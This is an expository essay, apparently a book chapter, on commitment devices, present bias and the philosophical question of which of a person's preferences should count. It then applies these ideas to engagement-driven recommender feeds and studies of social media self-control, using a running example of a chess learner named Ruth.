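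Few members seem to have misread the questions. Members who expected to make many visits thought they would probably succeed under a contract to go more and fail under one to go less, and only 3.5% of members failed an attention check. Carrera and colleagues think instead that people estimate the value of unfamiliar contracts very roughly, and that some like saying yes to offers.

Mistakes of this kind exaggerate demand when few people want the contract. Suppose 5% of people want it and everybody chooses wrongly 10% of the time. Nine in ten of those who want it accept, which is 4.5% of everyone. One in ten of the other 95% also accept, which adds 9.5%. So 14% sign up, and about two-thirds of them didn't want the contract.

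Some of the demand was probably genuine, since 64% accepted the target of eight visits while no more than 34% accepted any contract to go less often. But eight was an easy target for people who expected to come 11 or 12 times without any payment. A target of 16 visits would have required a real change from most members, and take-up was no higher than for the contracts to go less often.

Better self-knowledge also reduced demand. Carrera and colleagues showed some members a graph of their own past visits and told them that earlier participants had overestimated their attendance by about one visit a week. These members forecast fewer visits and were less likely to accept a contract to go more. Presumably they saw that they might miss the target and lose the $80. Among all members who accepted the 12-visit contract and then received it, 35% missed the target.

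Among members who received the contract at random, it raised attendance over the four weeks by 3.5 visits for those who had wanted it and by 4 visits for those who had not. Asking for the contract therefore did not identify the people on whom it would work best, unlike in Malawi, where the people who asked for a commitment were those whom an appointment would help most.

### Commitment that nobody asks for

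People do accept many restrictions when they come with something else. Laibson (2018), in *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium*, lists employers who set intermediate deadlines, doctoral programmes with compulsory milestones, teachers who ban laptops, and mortgages that require monthly payments. These restrictions all help people who would otherwise procrastinate, but the institutions that impose them seldom advertise them.

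Laibson suggests that many people choose an employer or a school by asking how satisfied its current and former members are, so a firm that holds its staff to deadlines can attract applicants who are sure they don't need that help. He cites an experiment by Anastassia Fedyk in which people had a β of about 0.82 for a dull task. They estimated other people's β at 0.87 and their own at 1.03, which suggests they recognized present bias in others but not in themselves.

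This works only if members can judge the benefits by the time someone asks them. Laibson expects it to fail for savings, health and education, where the benefits come years later. After a month, for example, a chess student can say whether she enjoyed her lessons, but she can hardly tell whether they will make her a good player.

### Phones and video feeds

Software is a partial exception to the missing market, perhaps because it is cheap and quick to set up. In *SwitchTube*, Lukoff, Rao and colleagues (2023) cite a review of 367 tools that let people limit their own device use. About 60% of the tools for Android phones could block apps, and about half of those for the Chrome browser could hide distracting features, such as Facebook's news feed.

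Aksoy, Lusher and Carrell (2023), in *From Distraction to Dedication*, studied an app called Pocket Points with 1,000 undergraduates at Texas A&M University. Students earn points for keeping their phones locked in university buildings and can exchange the points for discounts in shops. They can unlock their phones at any time, so the commitment is soft. Asking a random half of the students to install the app raised the share who used it during the term by 19 percentage points. The students who were asked reported less distraction in class, and their grades were 0.05 to 0.07 points higher on a four-point scale, although that estimate is imprecise. Students who used the app also seem to have studied less on campus outside class. Students may have installed the app for the discounts, so installing it doesn't show that they wanted to be restricted.

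Lukoff and colleagues asked 606 American YouTube users what they would like to change about their viewing. About half were trying to change it or planned to within a month. Only about a third of their goals were to watch less, while about half were to watch different things, such as more educational videos and less comedy. A time limit doesn't help people watch different things, and it blocks the useful videos along with the rest.

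The researchers therefore built an app in which people could switch between a home page full of recommendations and one that starts with a search box. Forty-six people who wanted to change their habits tried three versions for a week each: one with recommendations, one with search, and one with the switch. They generally found that the switch let them keep to their goals without giving up recommendations they enjoyed. The trial was short, though, and users could switch back to the recommendations whenever they were tempted.

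Stricter tools reduce screen time more, but frustrated users often abandon them. Apple's Screen Time lets people dismiss their own limit with a tap, while the program Freedom can block websites with no way to override the block. People who used another tool, HabitLab, tended to start with difficult settings, which more closely reflected their aspirations, and then drift towards easier ones they were willing to put up with.

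### What people will pay

When commitment is free, many people accept it. In the Berkeley transcription experiment, 48 of 80 subjects chose to bind themselves to the division of work they had made in advance. According to Laibson, they were generally unwilling to pay anything for this. Only about a third of them had shown present bias in their work choices, so some who accepted may have had no reason to refuse. Frank Schilbach's trial with drinkers in India is the main exception to this unwillingness to pay. John reports that 49% of them chose payments that depended on staying sober when this cost them nothing, and that 32% still did so when it meant giving up money.

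Carrera and colleagues also measured willingness to pay without using a yes-or-no choice. They asked gym members how many visits they would make if they earned $1 for each, and how much that offer was worth to them. On average, people expected to earn $12.92 but valued the offer at $18.30. The difference suggests that they valued the motivation as well as the money, although some of it may reflect a liking for any offer. When the payments were large, people valued the offer at less than they expected to earn, as in Acland and Levy's study. They may still have wanted motivation, because some of the money only compensates them for the effort of extra visits.

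Carrera and colleagues calculated that members would pay about $1.78 for each additional visit by their future selves, excluding the unusually high value that people put on the first dollar. In their model, present bias leads people to ignore about $4.39 of a visit's long-run benefit when they decide whether to go, so members would pay for roughly two-fifths of what they neglect. The $4.39 estimate depends on the model's assumptions, but a fraction well below one fits the evidence that people underestimate their own present bias.

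Counting only paid commitments would therefore miss much of people's wish to do better. Free commitments would reveal more of it, but would also attract people who had misjudged the offer or accepted it out of politeness. Ruth might turn on the ten-minute setting if it were free and leave it off if it cost a pound a month, though she wanted to become good at chess just as much in both cases.

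## Which of a person's preferences should count

On Sunday Ruth wants to study, and on Tuesday evening she wants the answer. A friend who could help her with only one of these would have to decide which to take seriously. Most people who write about self-control side with Sunday. They seldom set out their reasoning in full, but it usually amounts to something like this:

1. People endorse their long-run aims when they think about them.
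2. An aim that a person endorses on reflection has authority over whatever she wants at the moment of acting.
3. When she acts against the aim, she therefore makes a mistake.
4. Someone who wants to help her should therefore serve the aim.

Surveys can show whether people endorse their aims, but not whether endorsement gives an aim authority or whether acting against an endorsed aim is a mistake. Critics have disputed every step of the argument.

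### Aims announced for show

Perhaps people say they want to study or save because it makes them look good. In *The Elephant in the Brain* (2018), the economist Robin Hanson and the writer Kevin Simler argue more generally that people often act to gain status or allies while giving more flattering reasons. People tend to believe these reasons themselves, they argue, because it is easier to convince others of something you believe. Ruth could then sincerely say that she wants to master chess when her real motive is to seem clever. Her evenings wouldn't be much of a failure, since talking about chess would already have got her some of what she was after.

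One of their examples is education. Students say they go to university to learn, yet they are pleased when a lecture is cancelled, and few people sit in on courses without enrolling. Employers also pay a large premium for completing the final year of a degree. This fits the idea that students mostly want the credential. But a present-biased student who did want to learn would also enjoy a cancelled lecture, so her pleasure is weak evidence about her aims.

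Watson suggests in *Free Agency* (1975) that if someone is never inclined to act on a supposed value, even in suitable circumstances, that counts against their really holding it. Ruth passes this minimal test of sincerity, because she opens the puzzle book most evenings and tries for thirty seconds. A harder test is whether people pursue an aim when nobody is watching. Friends and colleagues can't usually see what someone pays into a retirement account, yet some of the employees Bhargava and Conell-Price studied raised their contributions after the offer of a small gift card. That is hard to explain if their wish to save was only talk. But most employees didn't respond to the offer, and they may have been insincere, anxious or busy. A more direct experiment would offer people the same help in public and in private, and see whether fewer wanted it in private.

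The answer matters to anyone trying to help, because if Ruth mainly wants to seem good at chess, being given clever moves to repeat at the club may suit her better than thinking for ten minutes.

### Resolutions made in a passing mood

An aim can also be sincere and short-lived. Suppose Ruth watches a film about a chess prodigy and vows at midnight to practise chess for three hours every day. By breakfast the idea seems absurd to her. Although her vow was about the long run, it depended on her mood at the time as much as any craving does.

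Choosing in advance doesn't remove this problem. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes a further result from Read and van Leeuwen's snack experiment. Workers chose a snack for the following week, some just after lunch and others late in the afternoon, when they were probably hungrier. The late-afternoon group picked more unhealthy snacks, whatever time of day the snack was due to arrive. Even with a week's delay, people's choices depended partly on how they felt when they chose.

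Watson recognises that a desire can change what a person judges worthwhile, but only while the desire lasts. He therefore identifies her values with the ends she would defend "in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment". A friend could roughly apply this test by asking Ruth what she values on several days. The midnight vow would fail, but her wish to become good at chess would probably pass.

But people also judge the same choice differently over time. *Anti-Anti-Anti-Paternalism* (2007) cites research by Ran Kivetz and a colleague which found that people tend to regret indulging themselves soon after they do it, but after enough time has passed, they tend to regret having chosen the virtuous option instead. If so, Ruth might wish on Wednesday that she had studied, and wish in twenty years that she had spent more of her evenings doing something else. It isn't obvious which of these counts as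 her considered view.

### The authority of a second-order desire

Suppose Ruth's aim is sincere and stable. Frankfurt's hierarchy of desires offers a reason to put it first. On this view, Ruth's desire to study is more truly her own because she sides with it, wanting it to be the desire she acts on.

Watson objects that a second-order desire is itself only a desire. Including it in the conflict adds another desire without showing why any of them should prevail. Ruth might be indifferent about which of her second-order desires prevails, just as Frankfurt's wanton addict is indifferent about his cravings. A third-order desire would raise the same question.

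Frankfurt foresaw this regress and replied that a person can commit herself to a desire so decisively that no question about higher orders remains. Watson calls this arbitrary, since refusing to go beyond a certain order of desire doesn't explain what is special about that order. Frankfurt later appealed instead to a person's satisfaction with her will as a whole. Rostbøll argues that this may end the regress but makes the free person look very much like the wanton, who isn't troubled by his desires either.

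In Watson's own view, authority comes from judging something to be worthwhile. He imagines a squash player who is losing badly and feels an urge to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. The player sees nothing good in doing this, so the urge gives him no reason to do it, not even a weak one. On this view, Ruth would normally start by asking what is worth doing with her evening. If she concludes that studying is, she will also want her desire to study to win, but that second-order desire gets its importance from her conclusion.

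Watson's account defends the second premise better than Frankfurt's, but it gives authority to fewer aspirations. Unlike the squash player, Ruth sees something good in what tempts her, because the answer is interesting and she is tired. For Watson, studying has authority only if she judges it better after considering all of that. "I want to be good at chess" isn't yet such a judgement, because it leaves out what she would give up.

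Economists do include the effort. They usually judge a person's welfare as if β were 1, a convention called the *long-run criterion*. A session that takes 6 units of effort and brings 8 of benefit is then worth 2, so Ruth should practise. If the benefit were only 5, she should skip it, even though it would improve her chess. So the preferences economists assign to a "long-run self" can conflict with the long-run aims a person states.

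A related convention is to use the preferences a person has at the start. Rasmusen (2012) describes a model of smoking by Jonathan Gruber and Botond Kőszegi that treats a smoker as a series of selves and assesses cigarette taxes by the welfare of the first self. The two conventions give the same result for Tuesday's practice, because on Monday β reduces the weight of the effort and the benefit equally.

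The better defence of both is that Ruth is one person who will have the benefit of Tuesday's session as well as the effort, and on Tuesday she gives the benefit less weight merely because it comes a day later. That is some reason to doubt her preference on Tuesday, although it doesn't prove that her preference on Sunday is correct. A weaker defence is that she approves of the session on every day except Tuesday. But Tuesday is when she has to do the work, and it isn't clear why her preference on the other days should prevail just because there are more of them.

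### Welfare economics without picking a self

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) tried to avoid deciding which of a person's conflicting choices should count. They treat one option as better for her than another only if it is *unambiguously chosen* over the other, meaning that she never chooses the second when the first is available, no matter how or when she makes the choice. If she chooses differently in different circumstances, they leave the two unranked.

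Suppose a Tuesday practice session takes 6 units of effort, β is 0.7, and Ruth might decide about it on either Monday or Tuesday. If the benefit is 10, she values the session at 0.7 × (10 − 6) = 2.8 on Monday and 0.7 × 10 − 6 = 1 on Tuesday. She would choose to practise on both days, so the criterion ranks practising as better for her. If the benefit is 5, she would skip it on both days, so skipping ranks as better. If it is 8, she would choose to practise on Monday but to skip on Tuesday, so the criterion ranks neither above the other. For this pair of choices, the criterion gives no ranking exactly when present bias would defeat her plan, and these are the cases that make people worry about self-control.

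The difficulty grows as the benefits get further away, because someone can make a long decision in many small steps and give up a little of the future at each one. Bernheim and Rangel allow for every such sequence of steps. They prove that one plan is unambiguously better than another only if it comes out ahead even when β reduces its benefits again for every further period of waiting, while β is applied only once to the other plan's. With a β of 0.95, periods of a day and no ordinary discounting, a benefit 180 days away in the plan being tested would count for 0.95¹⁸⁰, or about 0.0001, of its full value. They accept that their criterion may therefore help with short-term procrastination but not with retirement saving. It would also be of little help in judging half a year of chess.

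Ruth's friend might try to settle the matter by asking which of her two choices she would like to count. Bernheim and Rangel reply that she would have to answer before Tuesday evening, while the effort was still distant. Her answer would therefore be another choice made at a distance, and it can't settle the disagreement between people who think such choices are wiser and people who think a person appreciates a reward properly only when it is in front of her. Watson's objection to Frankfurt is much the same, and the point also applies to commitment devices. If Ruth locks away the solutions on Sunday, she shows that she is serious about studying, but not that her preference on Sunday should count over her preference on Tuesday.

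One way to narrow the disagreement is to set aside choices that people make without understanding their options. American visitors to Britain sometimes look only to the left before stepping into the road and are hit by traffic from the right, but nobody concludes that they wanted to be hit. Bernheim and Rangel argue that drug cues can similarly disrupt an addict's ability to forecast rewards, so choices made around those cues are a poor guide to the addict's welfare. If Ruth wrongly believes on Tuesday that one more answer will do her no harm, her friend has a reason to discount that choice. But the same test can count against choices made in advance, since a new gym member who overestimates how often she will come is misinformed when she signs the contract.

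Bernheim and Rangel also consider counting only choices in which someone settles a whole plan at once. The best plan is then the one she would choose at the very beginning, which comes close to the economists' convention if the first period is short. The first self prevails because only she has no past. Nobody can choose her own past, so later choices don't reveal whether she is glad of what she did earlier. On Wednesday Ruth might be delighted that she rested on Tuesday, but none of her choices would show it. Economists' inability to observe such preferences is a weak reason to give the first self authority over all the later ones.

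### Inconsistency and mistakes

Many behavioural economists treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to work out what the person would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited intelligence and perfect self-control. Infante and colleagues call this *preference purification*. They object that it assumes each person has an inner rational agent with a complete set of preferences hidden by psychological flaws, even though psychologists have found no such agent.

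Infante and colleagues test the idea that removing a person's errors would reveal what he really prefers. Their example is Joe, a cafeteria customer who chooses whichever of cake and fruit is more prominently displayed. They compare him with SuperReasoner, who has Joe's tastes and feelings but makes no errors, forgets nothing and has perfect self-control. SuperReasoner knows how much pleasure the cake would give him and how much good the fruit would do. Infante and colleagues see no reason why these facts must determine a single correct choice. If they don't, SuperReasoner can take whichever is at the front without breaking any rule of reasoning. Removing Joe's errors would not reveal what he really prefers, because he may have no settled preference.

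Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes, such as picking an expensive electricity tariff when another supplier sells the same electricity for less. Overpaying for gym visits is a similar mistake, unless the member is deliberately paying for motivation. Staying at home instead of going to the gym is different, because an evening at home and an evening at the gym are not the same product.

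*The Econ within or the Econ above* offers a defence of purification. Economists can appeal to structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, without making the odd assumption that a perfect reasoner is hidden inside her. But Ruth could make her attitudes fit together by studying on Tuesdays or by giving up her aim, and coherence alone doesn't favour either.

Whitman and Rizzo (2015) argue in *The Problematic Welfare Standards of Behavioral Paternalism* that economists adopted the standard axioms of consistency because they were useful in models, and that reasonable people may break them. They add that even if breaking them were irrational, this wouldn't entitle anyone to pick one of a person's inconsistent preferences and call it the true one.

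Grüne-Yanoff (2021), in *Boosts*, thinks they go too far in a later book. They want to judge people's choices by whether people achieve their own goals. But if goals may conflict, change at any moment and exist only in the act of choosing, no choice could fall short of them, and whatever a person did would be best for her. Grüne-Yanoff argues that some consistency is necessary because a person whose aims defeat one another can't shape the world according to them.

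He seems right that a person can make mistakes by her own standards, but Whitman and Rizzo also seem right that inconsistency doesn't show which choice was the mistake. To find out, we need to know more about what happened. If Ruth thinks as she types that she ought to keep looking at the board, she judges her own act to be the worse one, and we can criticise it without inventing a rational agent. Joe is different because he has no opinion about cake and fruit for his choice to contradict. If Ruth sincerely thinks that tonight is an exception, she has two opinions, and her friend needs some reason to trust Sunday's over tonight's. If she has honestly changed her mind about how to learn, she may have made no mistake.

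### When the lapse is better than the principle

Someone who acts against her own judgement may still do the right thing. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn travels down the Mississippi with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Huck believes he is helping to steal from Jim's owner and resolves to turn Jim in. But when two armed men ask whether the man on his raft is white or black, he says "white". Afterwards he reproaches himself for being weak.

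The philosophers Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder call this *inverse akrasia* in *Praise, Blame and the Whole Self* (1999). Arpaly argues that Huck deserves praise because he is responding to Jim's humanity, which is what makes protecting Jim right, even though Huck couldn't explain it that way. According to Tappolet's survey, Aristotle had already reported a sophistical argument that folly combined with akrasia amounts to virtue.

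A defender of the second premise could say that Huck's principle isn't really his. Watson notes that someone may feel that "divorce is wicked" purely because of her upbringing, without judging that it is. But Huck would probably stand by his principle when calm, since he knows no other morality. The defender could add that Huck would reject it if he understood more. That is plausible, but it gives authority to what Huck would endorse with that understanding, and nobody can learn that by asking him as he is now.

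The same thing can happen when no moral question is involved. Imagine a dieter who allows herself so little food that she is always cold and tired, and who believes that eating any more would be weak. On her birthday, she has dinner with friends and hates herself for it. Robert Audi argues that an akratic act can be rational on balance if the judgement it goes against conflicts with the person's other beliefs and wants. Alison McIntyre adds that people can be sensitive to reasons they fail to recognise when they deliberate. Watson points out that most of us would feel a loss if tasteless capsules replaced meals and did away with hunger. If the dieter would feel this too, her rule leaves out something she values.

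Her lapses are more informative if they follow a pattern. If she breaks the diet only for dinners with friends, she may be responding to something worthwhile that her rule ignores. That is less likely if she breaks it whenever she passes a vending machine. Ruth's record could help in the same way. If she keeps to her ten minutes on puzzles near her own level and gives up only on those far beyond it, her rule may be at fault, and a friend who enforced it would not be helping her.

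### Wanting to value something

A helper sometimes has to act on incomplete evidence like this. Infante and colleagues discuss a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient whose earlier answers contradict one another. They accept that the doctor may make the answers consistent to reach a decision, provided she doesn't claim to have discovered what the patient truly prefers. Ruth is awake, so her friend can keep asking her, though she may not yet be able to say what she wants.

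Agnes Callard, an American philosopher, describes this condition in *Aspiration* (2018). She uses the word to mean trying to acquire a value that one doesn't yet fully have. One of her examples is a student in a music appreciation class who finds the symphonies dull, but suspects they contain something worth loving and wants to learn to hear it. Callard contrasts her with an ambitious person, who pursues something whose value she already grasps, such as wealth or fame.

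The student can't give the reasons a music lover would give, because she doesn't feel their force. She may need the prospect of a good grade to keep her listening, but she would be disappointed if she passed the course and still heard nothing in the music. Callard says that she acts on *proleptic* reasons, which anticipate a value she will understand only later. Such reasons appeal partly to the person she is now, but also depend on the person she is trying to become.

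Alasdair MacIntyre's *After Virtue* (1981) gives a similar case. An adult pays a child in candy to play chess, with extra candy for winning. While the child cares only about the candy, he has every reason to cheat if he can get away with it. In time he may come to enjoy the analysis and imagination the game requires, and if he then cheats he defeats himself. His early choices and statements couldn't have revealed this interest, because it didn't exist yet. Unlike the child at the start, Ruth has an aspiration. She has noticed that strong players find some positions beautiful, and she would like to see what they see.

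Ruth's choices on Tuesday evening express the values she already has, and asking for the answer fits those values well enough. Her stated aim points only vaguely towards the new value. If her friend asks what is so good about chess, she may mention concentration or winning, and an expert might find both answers irrelevant. Purifying her preferences wouldn't help either, because it would make her present values consistent, and she is trying to acquire a new one. Nobody could simply give her the missing information, since much of what she wants to know is what the game is like for someone who has learned to see it.

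Callard therefore judges the aspirant's efforts by the later person's standards. This gives Ruth's long-run aim a kind of authority that doesn't depend on second-order desires or on the size of β. But people often grow to like whatever they have become. If Ruth gave up chess for pottery, she might be just as pleased in ten years, and so might someone who had drifted into watching television every night. Callard treats aspiration as a form of learning, which implies that Ruth could be right or wrong about the value of chess and that her later satisfaction doesn't show which.

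In the meantime, her friend can look at how her aim changes. If practice is teaching her to value the game, she should begin to notice things she used to miss, want harder puzzles and describe her aim more specifically. If after a year of honest effort she still finds nothing to value in the game, she has a good reason to stop that she didn't have when she started.

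## Feeds that learn from what people click

Ruth's friend can keep asking her what she wants, but the software that picks her videos has little information about her except what she clicks, how long she watches and how often she comes back. This kind of recommender system is a simple form of responsive AI, which decides what to do for a person based on her choices, requests and ratings in the moment.

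*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) describes how Twitter's system worked in April 2023. For each post, the system predicted ten kinds of behaviour, such as whether the user would repost it, reply to it or linger on it for at least two minutes. Companies call such behaviour *engagement*, and they usually rank posts by how much of it they expect. This applies revealed preference on a huge scale, treating whatever people engage with as what they want. Many platforms also ask users what they would like to see, but they collect far fewer answers than clicks.

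Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, argue that a feed that learns from clicks can serve people badly even if the platform cares only about their good. They compare the platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips and kindly refills it, although the guest was hoping that someone would take the bowl away. On this account, advertising is not the only cause of the problem, though critics often blame it because companies that sell adverts earn more when people stay longer.

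### An impulsive system and a reflective one

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a person watches a stream of items, and two systems share control of when she stops. Each item gives the reflective system an average value of v and takes time she could have spent on something worth W. After each item, there is a probability q that she would still gain from another. Otherwise, further items in that session are worth nothing to her.

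The user's impulsive system responds only to the item in front of her. With probability p, the item appeals to that system, and she goes straight on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the *moreishness* of the content.

On average, she gains from 1/(1 − q) items before she has had enough. She then stays for as long as the impulsive system keeps her there, which adds an average of p/(1 − p) items that cost time and bring her nothing. So

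session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Suppose Ruth watches chess clips with v = 1.5, W = 1 and q = 0.8. The table shows what happens if the platform increases only the clips' moreishness.

| p | Items she gains from | Further items | Session length | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | −1.5 |

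A platform that measured only session length would count each step down the table as an improvement.

Ruth would never start the nine-item session if she saw it coming. In the model, her reflective system decides whether to open the app, and it forecasts the session correctly. It keeps her away once the net benefit falls below zero, which happens when p passes 0.714. Just before that point, her sessions last 7.5 items and the app is worth nothing to her. In the platform's data, her sessions therefore lengthen steadily from 5 items to 7.5 as p rises, and then stop. Kleinberg and colleagues think this explains why the people who announce that they are deleting their accounts are often the heaviest users.

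People who misjudge themselves may not quit. Suppose p is 0.8 but Ruth believes it is 0.6. She expects a net benefit of 2.5 − 1.5 = 1, so she opens the app, but she loses 1.5. She could repeat this every evening, much as the gym members kept paying for visits they didn't make, and her usage data would look like a loyal user's.

The model also defines a person's real benefit as the reflective system's gains, though which preferences should count is disputed. Someone who thought the pleasure of the extra clips also mattered would estimate a smaller loss for Ruth.

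### When more use does mean more benefit

Longer sessions may leave a user better or worse off. Suppose Ruth's clips have no moreishness (p = 0) and her sessions last 5 items. If the platform finds clips that hold her real interest for longer, raising q from 0.8 to 0.83, her sessions lengthen to 6 items and her net benefit rises from 2.5 to 3. If it makes the clips more moreish instead, raising p to 0.5, her sessions also lengthen to 6 items, but her net benefit falls to 1.5. The platform can't tell these changes apart by looking at session length.

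Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the most engaging content can differ from the content that is best for the user for only two reasons. It may be more moreish, or it may occupy the user for longer while giving her less per item, like a long series of instructional videos when one short video would have been enough. If no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximising engagement comes close to maximising benefit to the user.

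Moreish content can also be better content. Suppose that v rises with p, so that v = 1.5 + p. Ruth's net benefit then climbs from 2.5 to a peak of about 4.0, when p is 0.55 and her sessions last 6.2 items. As sessions lengthen further, her benefit falls, reaching zero at nearly 12 items, the longest sessions she would accept. Engagement is therefore a good guide to her benefit only until sessions reach 6.2 items.

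A platform could also look for the turning point by asking people how satisfied they are after sessions of different lengths, or by checking whether fewer people open the app while those who do stay longer. Another option is to insert a break, which gives people who were only hooked a chance to leave. People who are still interested will carry on afterwards, so if many leave at the break, that suggests the content is moreish.

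### Why recommending only worthy items fails

If a well-meaning platform ignored clicks and recommended whatever would do each person the most good, people might not follow its recommendations. *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2025) illustrates this with a story about one of its authors, whose first DVD order from Netflix was *Lawrence of Arabia*, which lasts nearly four hours. The author returned it unwatched four months later, and finally saw the film on a 15-hour flight, where there was little else to do.

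In their model, each item has some *enrichment*, the value that a person really wants from it, and some *temptation*, its immediate pull. She picks the option with the highest choice score:

λ × enrichment + (1 − λ) × temptation

where λ (lambda) lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much enrichment influences her choices. She can also leave the platform and do something else, which Anwar and colleagues call her outside option. Let λ be 0.25 for Ruth, and suppose she faces some of these options one evening:

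| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long documentary about chess | 8 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Lively chess lesson | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Celebrity gossip | 0 | 9 | 6.75 |
| Outside option: scrolling in another app | 1 | 6 | 4.75 |
| Outside option: her puzzle book | 9 | 2 | 3.75 |

If Ruth would otherwise be scrolling, recommending the documentary does her no good, because she scrolls anyway and gains 1. If the platform recommends the lesson instead, she watches it and gains 5, although it is less enriching than the documentary. If the platform offers the gossip as well, she picks that and gains nothing. When users face temptation, an extra suggestion can do any amount of harm, whereas in standard theories of recommendation it can't hurt, because the user can ignore it.

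If Ruth would otherwise have opened her puzzle book, the lesson leaves her worse off, because it draws her from an evening worth 9 to one worth 5. The platform would now serve her better by recommending the documentary, which she will turn down in favour of the book. A platform designed to help her would sometimes have to recommend something dull enough that she leaves.

Anwar and colleagues propose that the platform calculate, for each item, how likely a user is to choose it, what she would gain from it, and what she would probably gain elsewhere if she didn't choose it. The platform then recommends the item with the highest expected total gain. They prove that doing this one choice at a time is also the best policy over many choices, provided that the platform knows what every item and outside option is worth to her and how likely each outside option is.

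No platform knows all this, so Anwar and colleagues propose estimating it from clicks, ratings and short surveys about what people do elsewhere. They assume that people give enrichment more weight when they rate something than when they choose it. That assumption may not hold when someone rates a chatbot's answer on the spot. In simulations with 1,000 users and 250 items, their method produced more enrichment than recommending by enrichment alone, temptation alone, ratings or clicks. When the outside options were poor, even recommendations based on clicks did better than those based on enrichment alone, because they kept people away from worse options elsewhere.

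The method also came first in a simulation built on real film ratings from the website MovieLens. MovieLens doesn't record which films people turned down, so Anwar and colleagues had to simulate those choices. They also assumed that temptation never affects ratings. All the simulated users chose exactly as the model predicts, so the results show that the method works if the model is right, but they don't show whether real people would benefit.

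Anwar and colleagues suggest letting users choose at the start between their system and one based on engagement. They expect everyone to choose theirs, because the reflective self would be choosing. They may be right, but Bernheim and Rangel's objection to settling the matter with a choice made in advance applies here too.

### Whether users can train the algorithm

Ruth could try to correct the feed by refusing to watch whatever wastes her time. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) calculates when this is worth the effort. In the model, her reflective system decides whether to start an item, and her impulsive system determines how long she stays with it. The algorithm recommends whatever it predicts she will engage with most, and it updates its estimate of her tastes each time she accepts or refuses an item.

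Suppose the feed can offer Ruth highlights of fast games, worth 8 to her, or lessons, worth 10. Highlights hold everyone's attention longer and most other users actually prefer them, so the feed starts with highlights. If she watches them, she gets 8 at every step and the feed keeps treating her like everyone else. If she refuses the first one, she gets nothing then, but the feed identifies her tastes and she gets 10 at every later step.

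Let γ (gamma) be the factor by which she discounts each further step. Watching highlights forever is worth 8/(1 − γ), and refusing the first is worth 10γ/(1 − γ), so refusing pays only if γ is above 0.8. Shirali restates this in terms of the user's *effective horizon*, 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly how many steps ahead she takes into account. Ruth's horizon has to be longer than 5 steps. In general, if the tempting item is worth a to her and the better item is worth b, she will train the algorithm only if her horizon is longer than

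b/(b − a).

If the highlights were worth 9.5, Ruth would need to look more than 20 steps ahead, because refusing one would mean giving up more for a smaller gain. A user who doesn't look far enough ahead keeps accepting the tempting items, and her loss grows with every step. Ruth's task is easier if enough other users share her tastes, since the feed may then offer lessons from the start.

A button for signalling disinterest also helps, even if using it is a small nuisance. Suppose the highlights hold people twice as long as the lessons do, and each click subtracts 1 from the value Ruth gets. She can click the button and still watch highlights about half the time without making them the more engaging option for the feed to show her. Her first step is worth 0.5 × 8 − 1 = 3 instead of nothing, and the horizon she needs drops from 5 steps to 3.5.

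The users in Shirali's model discount exponentially and stick to a strategy once they have chosen it. Present bias would make training much harder. Suppose Ruth has a β of 0.7 and hardly any other impatience. If she refuses the highlights now instead of at the next step, she loses 8 immediately and gains 10 one step later, which is worth only 7 to her now. So she prefers to start training the feed at the next step. If she is naïve, she will keep putting it off, however far ahead she looks.

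The model also assumes that users know how rewarding each kind of item is. Callard's music student doesn't know this yet. An aspirant like her could easily train a feed towards the tastes she is trying to leave behind.

### How much social media use comes from self-control problems

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) reports a 2020 trial in which about 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded how they used their phones. The trial covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. Some participants, picked at random, could earn $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. A separate random draw determined who could set daily time limits, which in most cases they couldn't override immediately.

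The payments cut use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. In the three weeks after the payments ended, the same people still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group, and in the next three weeks 12 minutes less. Using the apps less for a while evidently made people want them less, which is how economists define a habit.

The limits cut use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. Nobody paid participants to set them, yet 78% set limits strict enough to bind and kept them into the final weeks. On average, people would have given up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks. Most commitment devices attract far less demand. But the surveys helped people set limits that matched the use they considered ideal, and Allcott and colleagues think the feature would have achieved less without this help. Before the trial, only 5% of participants used any app to limit their phone use.

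People in the control group used the apps for about 4% longer than they predicted. They were much better forecasters than the gym members, perhaps because the researchers reminded them of their recent use each time.

Allcott and colleagues combined these results to estimate how much use comes from self-control problems. If a price of $2.50 an hour cuts use by 56 minutes a day, a price of about $1.09 would cut it by 24 minutes, which is what the limits achieved in the first three weeks. Temptation therefore raises use by as much as a discount of $1.09 an hour would. Habit adds to this effect because extra use today raises use in later weeks. The model implies that, in the long run, people without self-control problems would use the apps for 48 fewer minutes a day, or 31% less.

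Only about half of those 48 minutes come directly from the limits, and the rest depends on the model of habit. If the model were right, the effect of the limits should have grown over the 12 weeks as people's habits weakened, but it shrank slightly. Allcott and colleagues suggest people may have lost some motivation to use the limits. On the other hand, most of the alternative assumptions they tried gave estimates above 31%.

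People vary widely around this average. In *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) estimate that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. They estimate the loss at about $4.62 per person over three weeks, or $20.3 billion a year for all American users. Other studies have valued a single platform's benefit to its users at $50 billion to more than $300 billion a year, so people can use social media more than they would like and still gain a great deal from it.

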